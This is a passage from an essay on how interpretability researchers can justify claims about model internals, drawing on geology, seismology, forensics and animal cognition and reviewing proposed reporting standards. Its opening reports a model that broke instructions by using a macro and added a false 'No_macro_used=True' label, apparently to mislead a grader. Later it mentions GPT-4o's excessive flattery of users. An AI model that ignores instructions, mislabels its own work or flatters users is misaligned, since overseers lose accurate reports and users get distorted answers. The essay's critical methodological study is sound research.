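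In other cases, neither source is enough. Haiku's written reasoning doesn't show why it worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, and neither does the graph, because it doesn't trace what made the model attend to the suggestion. Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a training task despite instructions not to, and added a false label to its output, a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions treat the label as a trick to mislead a grader, but the output contains nothing about a motive. Researchers could test for that motive by checking whether the label disappears when the model has good reason to think that nobody will grade its work, or when they steer against the idea of a grader.

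## How other fields justify claims about what nobody saw

Nobody has watched a model form a motive. Scientists in other fields also make claims about things nobody saw, and some of those claims are very secure. Geologists are confident that an asteroid hit the Earth about 66 million years ago, and seismologists that the Earth has a solid inner core. Forensic scientists tell juries which gun fired a bullet, but their record is much weaker. For each field, we can ask what people measure, what they infer from it, what justifies the inference, and how they find their mistakes.

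### Traces that tell rival histories apart

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) argues that historical scientists test hypotheses about the remote past without relying on experiments. They start from puzzling traces, propose several incompatible explanations, and then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for clearly better than the others do. Cleland was replying to Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who had argued that such hypotheses are unscientific because no experiment can test them.

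Her main case is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which she discusses most fully in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011). Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including a pandemic, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanism and a meteorite, and most of them suspected that nobody would ever know. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the thin layer of clay that marks the extinction took to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested using the metal iridium as a clock, because meteorite dust supplies it at a known, constant rate. The clay turned out to contain 30 times as much iridium as the limestone above and below it, and later tests found excess iridium around the world.

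Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust because most of it sank while the planet was forming, whereas asteroids usually have more. But volcanoes bring up material from deep in the Earth, and there were huge eruptions in the Deccan region of India at about the right time. The iridium therefore favoured an impact or volcanic eruptions over the other explanations. Geologists then found quartz grains in the clay with a cross-hatched pattern of fractures that only enormous pressure produces. At the time, they knew of such grains only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. The iridium and the quartz together convinced most scientists that a meteorite had struck.

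Geologists later identified a crater of the right size and age at Chicxulub in Mexico. Cleland notes that failing to find one would have been weak evidence against an impact, because the Earth's active geology could have destroyed the crater. A missing trace is evidence against an event only if the trace would probably have survived.

None of this showed that the impact had killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to show whether the extinctions happened within a few years or over as much as 500,000. Palaeontologists had to collect new evidence for this second claim. They found that ammonites, a group of shelled sea creatures, continued up to the clay and then vanished. Pollen from flowering plants also stopped there, and large numbers of fern spores appeared above it. Ferns quickly colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted. Similarly, the two parts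 of the claim that Claude planned its rhyme needed separate experiments.

Scientists still disagree about how much volcanic eruptions contributed to the extinction. *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism relative to the Cretaceous-Paleogene (K-Pg) mass extinction* (2025) concludes that the eruptions contributed to environmental stress before the extinction. Eos, an Earth science magazine, describes climate and habitat modelling in which the impact was the main cause, through a winter that might have been more than 60°C colder than usual. Both could be right, since the eruptions could have weakened species that the impact then killed off. Researchers also keep finding new kinds of trace. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues used another metal in the same layer to identify the type of asteroid in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*.

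Cleland cautions that a smoking gun shows only that one hypothesis is better than the rivals people have thought of, and the true explanation may never have occurred to anyone. Likewise, when a label such as "deception" fits a feature better than the two or three others a researcher tried, the correct label may be one the researcher never considered.

### Why a model run leaves fewer traces

Cleland thinks historical science works as well as it does because events leave many scattered effects. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, a few pieces of glass are enough to show that the window broke. A criminal can easily refrain from committing a crime, but hiding one afterwards means removing every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately.

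This picture fits the inside of a finished model run poorly, because activations leave no scattered traces once they are overwritten. If the developer deletes the transcript and the logs, nothing may remain of the run. A model that acts on other systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, leaves more traces, but these are mostly evidence of what it did rather than what it computed.

When an activation patch gives a baffling result, researchers who still have the model can usually design another control and re-run the model the same day. Cleland describes a case where scientists didn't have this option. In 1976 the Viking landers tested Martian soil for life by adding nutrients labelled with radioactive carbon. The soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil with microbes in it would. Heating a sample to 160°C for three hours, the one control planned in advance, stopped the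 reaction, which also suggested life. But when the landers gave the first sample more nutrients, some of the existing gas disappeared instead of a new burst appearing. Nobody had expected this, and the landers could not carry out a new experiment to explain it. Most scientists now favour a chemical explanation, though two of the original investigators went on insisting that they had found life.

A repeatable experiment can show that a process is possible without showing that it happened. In 1953 Stanley Miller produced amino acids, some of the building blocks of life, by passing electrical discharges through a mixture of gases. Scientists later found that amino acids form under many other conditions, and came to doubt that Earth's early atmosphere resembled Miller's mixture. Likewise, an experiment on a toy network can show that a mechanism is possible, but not whether a large model uses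 it.

### When the traces run out

Some facts about the past left hardly any direct traces. Adrian Currie argues in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* that scientists can then use the way past facts depend on one another. His example is whether sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, were warm-blooded. Their bones show that they grew from about 5 kilograms to about 50,000 kilograms in around 20 years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded animal of that size would have needed a vast amount of food, by one estimate 237 kilograms of plants a day. Sauropods could have eaten that much because their long necks let them reach a lot of food without moving their bodies, and they swallowed without chewing.

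Evidence about how sauropods fed bears on claims about their body temperature, and the reverse. This could become circular if each claim rested only on the other, but each also has separate support. For example, researchers have estimated how nutritious Jurassic plants were by fermenting their living relatives. Claims about a proposed circuit also need separate support. If one attention head is supposed to detect a repeated name and another to use the result, each finding makes the other more plausible, but only if researchers have tested each head on its own.

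The philosopher Derek Turner predicted that scientists would probably never know what colour the dinosaurs were. *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner 2015) explains how this turned out to be wrong. Jakob Vinther was studying pigment in squid ink when he thought of looking in fossil feathers for melanosomes, the tiny structures that contain pigment. In living birds, the shape of melanosomes is correlated with their colour, and in 2010 researchers used this to infer that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

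The inference from melanosomes to colour has several weak points. NC State's *True Colors* (2015) raises the possibility that the supposed melanosomes are impressions of microbes that coated the feather. Other researchers heated feathers under pressure to imitate fossilisation and found that the melanosomes shrank. One team concluded from melanosomes that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers. Another team mapped chemical remains of pigment across a whole feather and found that it was lighter, with dark edges and tips.

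Turner thinks his prediction was reasonable given what people knew before 2008. He also thinks one success is no better an argument that scientists will always find a way than a few unsolved problems are for pessimism. People who expect that nobody will ever read a model's beliefs from its activations, or that somebody certainly will, are making the same kind of prediction with less evidence.

### The Earth's inner core

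After an earthquake, seismologists measure when and how strongly the ground moves at stations around the world. Seismic waves change speed and direction as they pass from one material to another, so their arrival times carry information about the materials they passed through.

By the 1930s, seismologists knew that the Earth has a core beginning about 2,900 kilometres down, and that it blocks one type of wave, as a liquid would. It bends the other type, called P waves, so a broad ring on the far side of the Earth from an earthquake should receive none directly. Faint P waves arrived there anyway, and most seismologists attributed them to diffraction, the spreading of waves around an edge. The Danish seismologist Inge Lehmann doubted this after studying records of a 1929 earthquake in New Zealand. In a 1936 paper called "P′", she modelled a simplified Earth in which waves have a constant speed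 within each shell, and showed that a smaller core inside the first one, where waves travel faster, would deflect some of them into the ring. She wrote only that the observations didn't contradict an inner core and were perhaps easier to explain with one.

Other kinds of evidence confirmed Lehmann's conclusion. Harold Jeffreys calculated in 1939 that diffraction would be too weak to account for the arrivals. In 1970 seismologists reported waves that had bounced off the inner core, some of them from underground nuclear explosions, whose time and place they knew exactly. The following year Adam Dziewonski and Freeman Gilbert analysed how the whole Earth vibrates after a very large earthquake and found frequencies that fit a solid inner core better than a liquid one. An error in timing one type of wave would hardly have produced all of these results. Lehmann's main conclusion held even though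 her estimate of the inner core's radius, about 1,400 kilometres, was later corrected to about 1,220.

Working back from the arrival times to the Earth's structure is an inverse problem, and inverse problems usually have many solutions. Suppose a wave goes straight down through two layers, each 1,200 kilometres thick. Its travel time is

$$t = \frac{1200}{v_1} + \frac{1200}{v_2}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are its speeds in the two layers. If $t$ is 250 seconds, the speeds could be 12 and 8 kilometres per second, or 8 and 12, or 9.6 in both. A better clock wouldn't help. A second wave that crosses only the upper layer, in 100 seconds, would settle that $v_1$ averages 12 and $v_2$ averages 8. But the upper layer might still consist of two halves with speeds of 10 and 15, which also give 100 seconds.

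In the late 1960s George Backus and Freeman Gilbert worked out how seismologists can calculate which averages all the fitting models of the Earth share, and how fine a detail the data can resolve, instead of choosing one model. In the example, the data determine the average speed in the upper layer but not the layer's internal structure. Similarly, all 12 placements of the surviving formulas in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network agreed on one neuron. But seismologists have a great advantage because they know the equations that predict a wave's arrival time from a given structure, and can test those equations on materials in a laboratory.

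### Accurate chemistry and an unsupported match

For several decades, the FBI linked bullets to suspects by their chemistry. Its examiners measured small amounts of up to seven elements, such as antimony, arsenic and copper, in a bullet from a crime scene and in a suspect's cartridges. If they couldn't tell the compositions apart, they might testify that the bullets came from the same source, and some even said the same box.

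In 2004 the US National Research Council reviewed bullet-lead analysis and found the chemistry sound, but saw problems in inferring a common source from matching compositions. A single uniform batch of lead could produce from 12,000 to 35 million .22-calibre bullets, and separate batches could also match by coincidence. Nobody had good data on how bullets from one batch spread across boxes, shops and towns. More precise measurements of the bullets would not have revealed these problems. Metallurgists, including the retired FBI examiner William Tobin, had already raised such objections using records from lead smelters.

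The FBI did have an error rate. In a set of 1,837 bullets, 693 of nearly 1.7 million possible pairs matched, or about one pair in 2,400. But the Bureau had picked those bullets because it thought they came from different sources, so they weren't a fair sample of what people own. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 60% of the .22 bullets for sale in a town came from one batch, and that the crime-scene bullet did too. An innocent owner's bullets would then match with probability 0.6. Even if the guilty person's bullets were certain to match, a match would multiply the odds of guilt by only

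$$\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.7$$

and not by 2,400. The FBI gave up the method in 2005.

A feature's activation strength can be measured precisely and still be a poor guide to what caused the activation if the feature often fires for reasons other than the one proposed.

The National Research Council extended its criticism in a 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, which found that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. A 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) separated two questions that courts had tended to treat as one. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates. It has validity as applied if a particular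 examiner can use it properly, did so in the case at hand, and reports the result without overstating it.

PCAST held that for methods depending on human judgment, the evidence has to come from tests in which examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. Fingerprint comparison passed. One study, by the FBI, implied a false-positive rate that could be as high as 1 in 306, and another, by a crime laboratory in Florida, implied one as high as 1 in 18. Both are upper limits, which allow for luck in the sample. If examiners make no false positives in $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is

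$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 100 perfect comparisons still leave room for a rate of about 3%. The US Department of Justice later objected that PCAST had been too narrow in what it accepted as proof of validity. That dispute concerns which studies count, and both sides accept that a method needs some evidence that it works.

A valid method can still go wrong in a single case. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched it to someone else. The Justice Department's inspector general found that once the examiners had noticed a real similarity, they began to see other details in the blurred print because they had seen them in Mayfield's. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that examiners record what they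 see in the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

This distinction applies to run claims. A probe's accuracy on thousands of texts is evidence of something like foundational validity. To use the probe on one run, an auditor also has to show that the run resembles the tested texts, that the activations are the right ones, and that the conclusion stays within what the tests covered. PCAST's advice to record details first applies too. A researcher who names a feature only after seeing the misbehaviour it is supposed to explain runs the same risk as the examiners in the Mayfield case. Lindsey and colleagues avoided that risk by labelling features first.

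### Behaviour and mechanism in animals

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. Hans was stopping his taps in response to tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. His correct answers to informed questioners had been no evidence that he was doing arithmetic rather than reading people, because either would have produced them.

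*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* applies this sort of reasoning to language models, drawing on comparative cognitive science. Let $H$ be a hypothesis about the strategy behind a performance, $E$ the result of a test, and $a$ an auxiliary factor, meaning something other than the ability that affects the result, such as motivation. If the auxiliary factor doesn't depend on the strategy, then

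$$P(H \mid E) \propto P(H) \sum_a P(a)\, P(E \mid H, a)$$

The sum averages over what researchers don't know about the auxiliary factor. Suppose an animal with an ability passes a test 90% of the time if it is motivated and 20% of the time if it isn't, while an animal without the ability passes 20% of the time whether or not it is motivated. If researchers think the animal was 80% likely to be motivated, the chance of failure is 24% if it has the ability and 80% if it doesn't, so a failure divides the odds that it has the ability by about 3.3. If they are less sure, and think it was only 50% likely to be motivated, a failure divides the odds by only about 1.8.

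Decades of research on people have given researchers strong prior probabilities and a good understanding of factors such as attention and memory, so a person's behaviour can distinguish well between hypotheses about how they do a task. According to the account, language models are different because researchers have weak priors about the strategies training produces and poorly understand how results depend on prompt format, how software cuts text into tokens, or the training data. Several hypotheses therefore fit the same behaviour, and mechanistic evidence should count for more. Animals presumably fall in between, since researchers can infer something about how a chimpanzee's mind might work from its shared ancestry with humans.

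The argument for giving behaviour less weight in language models is persuasive, but it doesn't show that every internal result deserves more. Mechanistic evidence goes into the same formula and has its own auxiliary factors, such as the choice of layer, autoencoder or ablation. Decoding tense from Ravichander and colleagues' networks hardly changed the odds that the networks had learned to use it, but an intervention with a good control can change such odds a lot.

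Researchers who record animals' brain activity face the same difficulty. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from cells in rats' brains that respond to particular places in a maze. When a rat paused at a fork, cells for places ahead of it sometimes fired, first along one path and then along the other. The recordings alone don't show that the rat used this activity to choose, so they don't establish that it was considering its options.

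*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) holds that when models and people behave differently, their mechanisms must differ, but that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. The second claim is right, but the first is slightly too strong on the Bayesian account, because two systems with the same strategy could behave differently if an auxiliary factor, such as the format of the question, affects only one of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks causal evidence about mechanisms highest for claims about machine cognition, but finds that most of the existing evidence is behavioural, with little from inside models that act as agents.

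### The fields compared

| | Historical sciences | Seismology | Forensic science | Animal cognition | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people measure** | Iridium, fossils, pigment structures | Arrival times, vibrations | Prints, marks, compositions | Choices, sometimes brain activity | Activations, weights, outputs |
| **What they infer** | A particular past event | Structures inside the Earth | A common source | An ability or strategy | A representation, plan or mechanism |
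| **What connects the two** | Knowledge of how traces form | Wave physics | Error rates from tests, where they exist | Theories of learning, evolution and the brain | Labels, probes, interventions |
| **How errors come to light** | New kinds of trace | Other kinds of wave | Samples with known sources | Controls for cues and motivation | Null models, controls, planted mechanisms |
| **Can they repeat the event?** | No | No, but new earthquakes occur | No | Roughly, though animals learn | Yes, with the weights and input |
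| **Can they change one part of it?** | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, any activation |
| **Does the object last?** | Traces decay | Yes | If the police store it well | The species does | Weights can, but new models replace old ones |

Of the five fields, interpretability is the easiest to do experiments in. Anyone with a network's design can make an untrained copy and check whether a method still finds what it found in the trained network, whereas seismologists can't test their methods on an Earth without a core. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a study in which research groups reached different results from the same brain-scan data on the same question. Interpretability researchers could easily run the same check by giving several teams one question and identical copies of a model.

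Interpretability researchers lack an agreed theory of the units they describe. Geology was once in a similar position. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, he could point to the matching coasts of Africa and South America and to similar fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. His hypothesis unified these traces better than its rival did, but nobody knew what could move a continent. Cleland writes that symmetrical magnetic stripes on the sea floor later gave compelling evidence of movement, but that the hypothesis wasn't widely accepted until plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Interpretability's features may be real units or, as the Apollo Research essay warned, patterns in the activations that the model doesn't use. Until researchers have a theory that distinguishes the two, a match between a feature and a concept will be harder to interpret than a match between a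 wave's arrival time and a layer of rock.

Interpretability researchers also have less time to check a claim. Researchers spent 35 years confirming Lehmann's proposal, and the Earth stayed the same throughout. AI companies replace their models within months, often before outsiders have checked a claim about the previous one. Openly available models such as GPT-2 small partly solve this, because anyone can download the same weights years later, much as biologists in different countries work on the same strain of fruit fly. But findings about one model may not hold for another. He et al. found different circuit sizes even among models that shared GPT-2 small's design, and a company's next model usually differs from its last in much more than its random starting point.

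## Proposed standards and the evidence each kind of claim needs

Interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments support. At least five proposals for standards to address this problem appeared between 2024 and 2026. Depending on the proposal, researchers would state their assumptions, test every step of an explanation, use the explanation to predict new cases, or report how uncertain it is.

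### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their rule from econometrics, which estimates economic causes and effects from data. Suppose people with more schooling earn more. Schooling may have raised their pay, or richer families may have given them both the schooling and the better jobs. Econometricians expect researchers to explain why their comparison isolates the effect of schooling. A study might compare people born just before and just after the cutoff for a change in the school-leaving age. Lin and Liu note that this practice hasn't ended disputes about causes, but it gives critics a specific assumption to challenge.

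Their rule for interpretability papers has five parts:

1. The abstract says whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning by which the evidence is supposed to single out that cause.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
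5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if a key assumption were false.

Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". When a patch changes the model's answer, it validates the claim that the patched component can affect the output. It identifies the component as part of the model's normal mechanism only if the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' two-number example. Similarly, steering with a feature can show that it affects behaviour, but treating it as a basic unit of the model is a separate assumption.

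The rule doesn't require the assumptions to be true, or even likely. An author who lists doubtful assumptions and admits that they are doubtful would still comply fully, and readers would at least know which assumptions to question.

### An audit of causal language

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that the rule is needed, choosing them to cover four kinds of method. One person coded all ten. No paper had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining how the two were connected, and three did so in part. The other two, both about how such scores can fail, kept the score and the claim separate.

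Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Again they found no paper with a section on identification assumptions, but this result is weaker than it sounds because abstracts don't show what sections a paper contains. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

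The coders disagreed often. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.26, which implies chance alone would have given about 42% agreement. Kappa for the substitution of scores was 0.43. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the settled answers on disclosure was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). Lin and Liu suggest the coders disagreed because papers state their assumptions unclearly. That may be right, but a vague coding rule would also make coders disagree.

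The audit is therefore poor evidence of how common the problem is, though it is decent evidence about the ten papers. Lin and Liu say they can't estimate the problem's prevalence, and their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on it.

In a larger pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers. They compared the level of causal evidence that each claim's method provides with the level that its wording suggests. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Much of this came from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely and others take to assert a cause. The study suggests that changing a few verbs would remove a lot of confusion. It doesn't show that half the claims are wrong, because the annotators included language models and a claim counted if it merely could be read as too strong.

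### Testing each step of an explanation

An author can disclose every assumption and still describe the wrong algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for this error. It treats an explanation as a short, readable program with one step for each stage of the network. The researcher also has to supply two translations, one from the network's activations to the program's symbols and one from the symbols back to activations.

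Write $s_i(x)$ for the network's activations after stage $i$ on input $x$, $z_i(x)$ for the program's state after step $i$, and $\tau_i$ for the translation into symbols. The first of their four axioms is

$$\Pr_x\big[\tau_i(s_i(x)) = z_i(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

for every stage, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the researcher is willing to accept. In words, the program and the network should nearly always be in the same state at every stage when they start from the same input. The second axiom tests one step at a time by giving the program the network's own state from the stage before. The third and fourth test the effect on the output. Researchers run the program up to some stage, or for a single step, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. The final answer should hardly ever change.

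The whole chain needs testing even when each step has been tested, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the program could be wrong on as many as 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model is 99.76% accurate. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different true/false assignments to the variables, and the model outputs yes if any of those neurons is strongly active.

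The account of the first layer matched the network on every test formula. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared a simple description with a more complicated one. The figures are upper limits on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons | Wrong about the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron responds if any of certain assignments makes the formula true | 30.9% | 0.29% |
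| Each neuron follows a more complicated rule about assignments | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description predicted the answer better, so a researcher who had checked only outputs would have preferred it, even though it was worse at predicting what the neurons did.

The axioms leave the researcher much freedom in choosing translations. To get these results, Palumbo and colleagues had to set the active neurons well above the cut-off for counting as active. Without this step, the swap changed up to 25% of the answers when they used the complicated description. They also tested a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. One intermediate stage matched perfectly when they counted two states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they rounded the numbers to one decimal place instead, the upper limit on the error rate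 was 100%. Anyone who reports that an explanation satisfies the axioms should therefore state what they counted as a match.

### Predicting new cases

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want developers to evaluate models using interpretability alongside behavioural tests. They think this would be justified only if interpretability claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To show why being falsifiable and reproducible isn't enough, they give the example of a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the system to choose the masculine form could be responding to doctors or to men. The system is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but it may be translating correctly if the neuron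 responds to men.

Both descriptions are falsifiable, and researchers could repeatedly reproduce the evidence for either one on similar sentences. The descriptions differ only in what they predict for new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their three criteria, and none meets all three. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. But grading methods seems too coarse, because the same method can support both careful and careless claims. For example, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict which sentences would confuse GPT-2 small, and the errors rose as predicted, so their claim was predictive whatever grade circuit analysis gets in general.

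Hu and colleagues also ask for predictions, but at every stage of an investigation. Researchers should treat their choice of unit (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis, then find out whether the model uses the information they decoded, what each component does, how the components' functions fit together, and what stays the same across models or training runs. At each stage, they should also ask how much of the result comes from their way of measuring. To test what a component does, researchers would say in advance which quantities should change after an intervention and which should not.

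Hu and colleagues give an example from mice of how jobs fit together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area keep up a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, which disturbed the pattern, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can keep the pattern going, and each can restore it in the other. Researchers who silenced only one side could have concluded that it hardly mattered.

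Hu and colleagues say their principles aren't a checklist. A study may address only some of them, and researchers may revisit their choice of unit after a later result. This suits research better than a fixed procedure would, but it makes compliance hard to judge. It is much easier for a reviewer to tell whether a paper has a numbered list of assumptions than whether the researchers reconsidered their units often enough.

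### Reporting uncertainty and rivals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the only one of the five proposals that requires a null model. It distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and they need different remedies:

- The estimate is noisy, or the researcher forgot to correct for many tests. More data or a correction helps.
- Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly. The researcher has to allow other kinds.
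- Several explanations fit equally well. More restrictions or new interventions may separate them.
- The researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another, for example by reporting that a concept is decodable as evidence that the network computes it. A null model can often expose this.

The paper proposes that researchers report how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies, which null models it beats, and which rival explanations haven't been ruled out. If asked, they should also be able to say which questions they wanted to answer, which explanations they allowed and how they measured error, though they don't need to write out the paper's formulas. Researchers can still choose the questions, allowed explanations and error measure to favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would see those choices.

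### What each claim needs

The proposals overlap enough to combine. The table below synthesizes them and the experiments behind them, but none of the proposals contains it in this form.

| Claim | Least evidence | Wording this allows |
|---|---|---|
| A reading | A log, or a re-run with the same weights and the whole input, with a margin for rounding | "At layer 12, over the line break, the first number was 0.37." |
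| Decodable information | A probe that works on new inputs and beats a suitable null model | "A probe can recover the rhyme family from this activation." |
| A cause on this run | A re-run of the same input with one stated change, and control changes of similar size | "On this prompt, replacing this activation with that one changed the answer." |
| A component's role | Interventions whose results fit the proposed role better than its main rivals, with much less effect on unrelated tasks | "On these prompts, this head copies the name it attends to." |
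| A general mechanism | Evidence for the parts and for how they fit together, tests on new kinds of input, an error rate, and a list of surviving rivals | "On inputs of these kinds, the model usually works like this. These other accounts also fit." |
| A plan or belief | A definition that experiments can test, evidence that the model uses the state as the definition requires, and correct predictions about new situations | "The model stored a rhyme and used it to choose earlier words, which is what we mean by 'planned'." |

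The wordings follow Joshi and colleagues in specifying which claims a result does and doesn't support. In their example, a successful probe supports the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here".

Researchers don't have to work through the rows in order. Someone can show that an activation affected one answer without training a probe. But a claim like "Claude planned this couplet" needs the evidence in two rows, because it is about both a plan and a single run.

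*Verdicts*, a page from a project on the validity of mechanistic claims, grades claims on five levels, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". The second level, "causally suggestive", requires that removing a component does more damage than removing a random set of the same size. The third adds that the component is sufficient and that removing it affects the target behaviour much more than other behaviours. The fourth requires agreement between methods that could fail for different reasons. A claim gets the level of its weakest kind of evidence, so a strong intervention result can't make up for an unreliable measurement.

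### One claim, rewritten

The full title of *Interpretability in the Wild* includes the phrase "a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small". Readers can easily take this to mean that the model does the task using only the circuit's 26 heads.

Lin and Liu use this paper as their example and list three assumptions that it should have declared: that the circuit contains every pathway involved, that patching doesn't switch on parallel circuits, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own results show that the first is false, because the circuit failed their completeness test. The backup heads they discovered are relevant to the second. Miller and colleagues later showed how much the circuit's score depends on how researchers calculate it, which is relevant to the third.

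Lin and Liu also complain that Wang and colleagues did not address Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways. The complaint is unfair because, by Lin and Liu's own account, that criticism appeared a year later. The disclosure rule would probably have changed the abstract more than the experiments.

At the strength its evidence allows, the claim might read:

> We kept 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages over similar sentences. On sentences built from the templates we tested, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name. Separate tests support roles for several groups of these heads, such as copying names to the output. This 26-head circuit is incomplete, because removing some heads affects it and the full model very differently. The 87% figure depends on our ablation method, and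 other sets of heads might perform equally well.

This claim is longer and less striking than the title. It doesn't cover any single sentence, because the circuit's score varies so much between sentences. Some parts of the claim have stronger evidence than others. Both weights and interventions support the role of the heads that copy names, while the statement about the whole set depends heavily on the method. *Verdicts* rates the circuit "causally suggestive" under the circuit's original evaluation. That seems fair for the whole circuit but harsh for its best-tested parts, and splitting the claim allows each to be graded separately.

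### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about whether its explanations are true. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that matter for AI safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can run today as stand-ins for the real goal. The post advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing first, and to design new ones only when those fail. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly propose judging findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

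Some evidence supports this view. Measures such as reconstruction error have misled researchers for years, and a proxy task can expose a useless method quickly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding any circuit. Potts supports interpretability, but he writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely first on large-scale adversarial testing of its behaviour.

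Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that researchers need some reason to expect that it will. Probes built on sparse autoencoders have done well on one set of texts and failed on another. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post that broadly welcomes the pragmatic turn, warns that a proxy tends to track its goal less closely as people optimise for it. *Dead Salmons* adds that a random network can also produce a score that looks useful, so pragmatists need null models too.

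Much of this disagreement disappears when the claim is about the tool. "This probe caught 90% of the deceptive replies in last month's traffic" is useful and needs no theory of deception, only the evidence in the table's second row. But to predict whether the probe will still work after the next round of training, a developer needs to know what it responds to. Leo Gao makes a related point in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending full understanding as a goal partly because it makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

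### Freedom to explore

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. The reader was objecting to demands for usefulness, but the argument applies equally to demands for rigour. Potts wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments.

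*Dead Salmons* exempts work that is meant to produce hypotheses. The table also leaves researchers free to run any experiment, and limits only what they say afterwards. The biologists who saw dots in blood platelets called them "dense bodies", a name that committed them to almost nothing and left them free to investigate. The problem arises when a researcher explores for months, finds a pattern and then reports it as if it had been the hypothesis from the start.

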